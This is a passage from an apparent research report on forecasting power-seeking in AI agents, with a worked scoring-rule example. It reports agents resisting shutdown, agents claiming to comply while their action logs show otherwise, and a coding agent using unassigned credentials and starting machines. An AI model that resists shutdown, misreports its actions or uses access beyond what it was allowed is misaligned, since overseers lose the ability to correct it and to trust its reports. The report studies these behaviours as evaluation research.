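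In DeepMind's shutdown experiment, test recognition may instead have increased resistance. In 89 per cent of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite an instruction to allow shutdown, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. A model that resists because it treats resistance as the puzzle might comply in real use. Forecasters therefore can't correct for test recognition by always raising or always lowering the measured rate. They would do better to build tests from real work and check how often the model recognises them as tests.

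### Models' predictions of their own behaviour

What agents say can be a poor guide to what they do, though asking a model what it would do takes less work than testing it thousands of times. In 43 per cent of the self-preservation cases that Zhang and colleagues found, the agent appeared to comply in conversation, but its action log showed that it never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken. Since self-preservation occurred in 26.4 per cent of runs, believing these assurances would have been a mistake in about 11 per cent of all runs (0.43 × 0.264).

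Some of these statements were false reports of what the agent had already done, so that isn't quite a measure of self-prediction. To measure it directly, developers could ask the coding agent in a fresh session how often it would start unassigned machines in a described set of tasks, then run those tasks and compare its prediction with what it does. They should also ask a different model to predict the agent's behaviour from the same description. If the other model does just as well, the agent's answer shows general knowledge about AI systems but no special knowledge of itself.

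### How to record and score a forecast

A forecast of power-seeking should be specific enough that people who disagree about the agent's goals would still agree on whether it came true. For the coding agent, a forecast might read, "In the second and third weeks after release, this version will use unassigned credentials in 5 per cent of the tasks where it finds them." The forecast should also specify who will check the tasks and how. The checkers should use records of the agent's actions rather than the agent's own account, which may be false.

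Test results need separate entries for starting machines to make a repair, keeping the credentials afterwards and resisting a request to stop, because a single figure for "power-seeking" would hide the differences between these behaviours.

Williams and colleagues score forecasts with a rule that gives the best expected result to a forecaster who reports the true rate. If a behaviour occurs in K of N cases and the forecast was p, the score per case is:

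−(K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)) / N

Lower scores are better. Suppose the agent uses the credentials in 40 of 1,000 tasks:

| Source of the forecast | Forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | 5% | 0.169 |
| Rate for the previous version | 1% | 0.194 |
| The agent itself, which said "no" 3,000 times out of 3,000 | 0.017% | 0.348 |

A perfect forecast of 4 per cent would have scored 0.168. Williams and colleagues convert K cases in N runs into a forecast of (K + ½)/(N + 1), because a forecast of exactly zero would receive an infinitely bad score after a single case. The agent's answers therefore become a forecast of 0.017 per cent rather than zero. Every such table should include the previous version's rate, since an expensive test that forecasts no better than that rate adds little.

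Forecasters should also keep a dated record of every change. Williams and colleagues discovered after seeing the results that they had entered one of the previous model's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting the figure changed their method's average score from better to worse than that of the simple forecast of no change.
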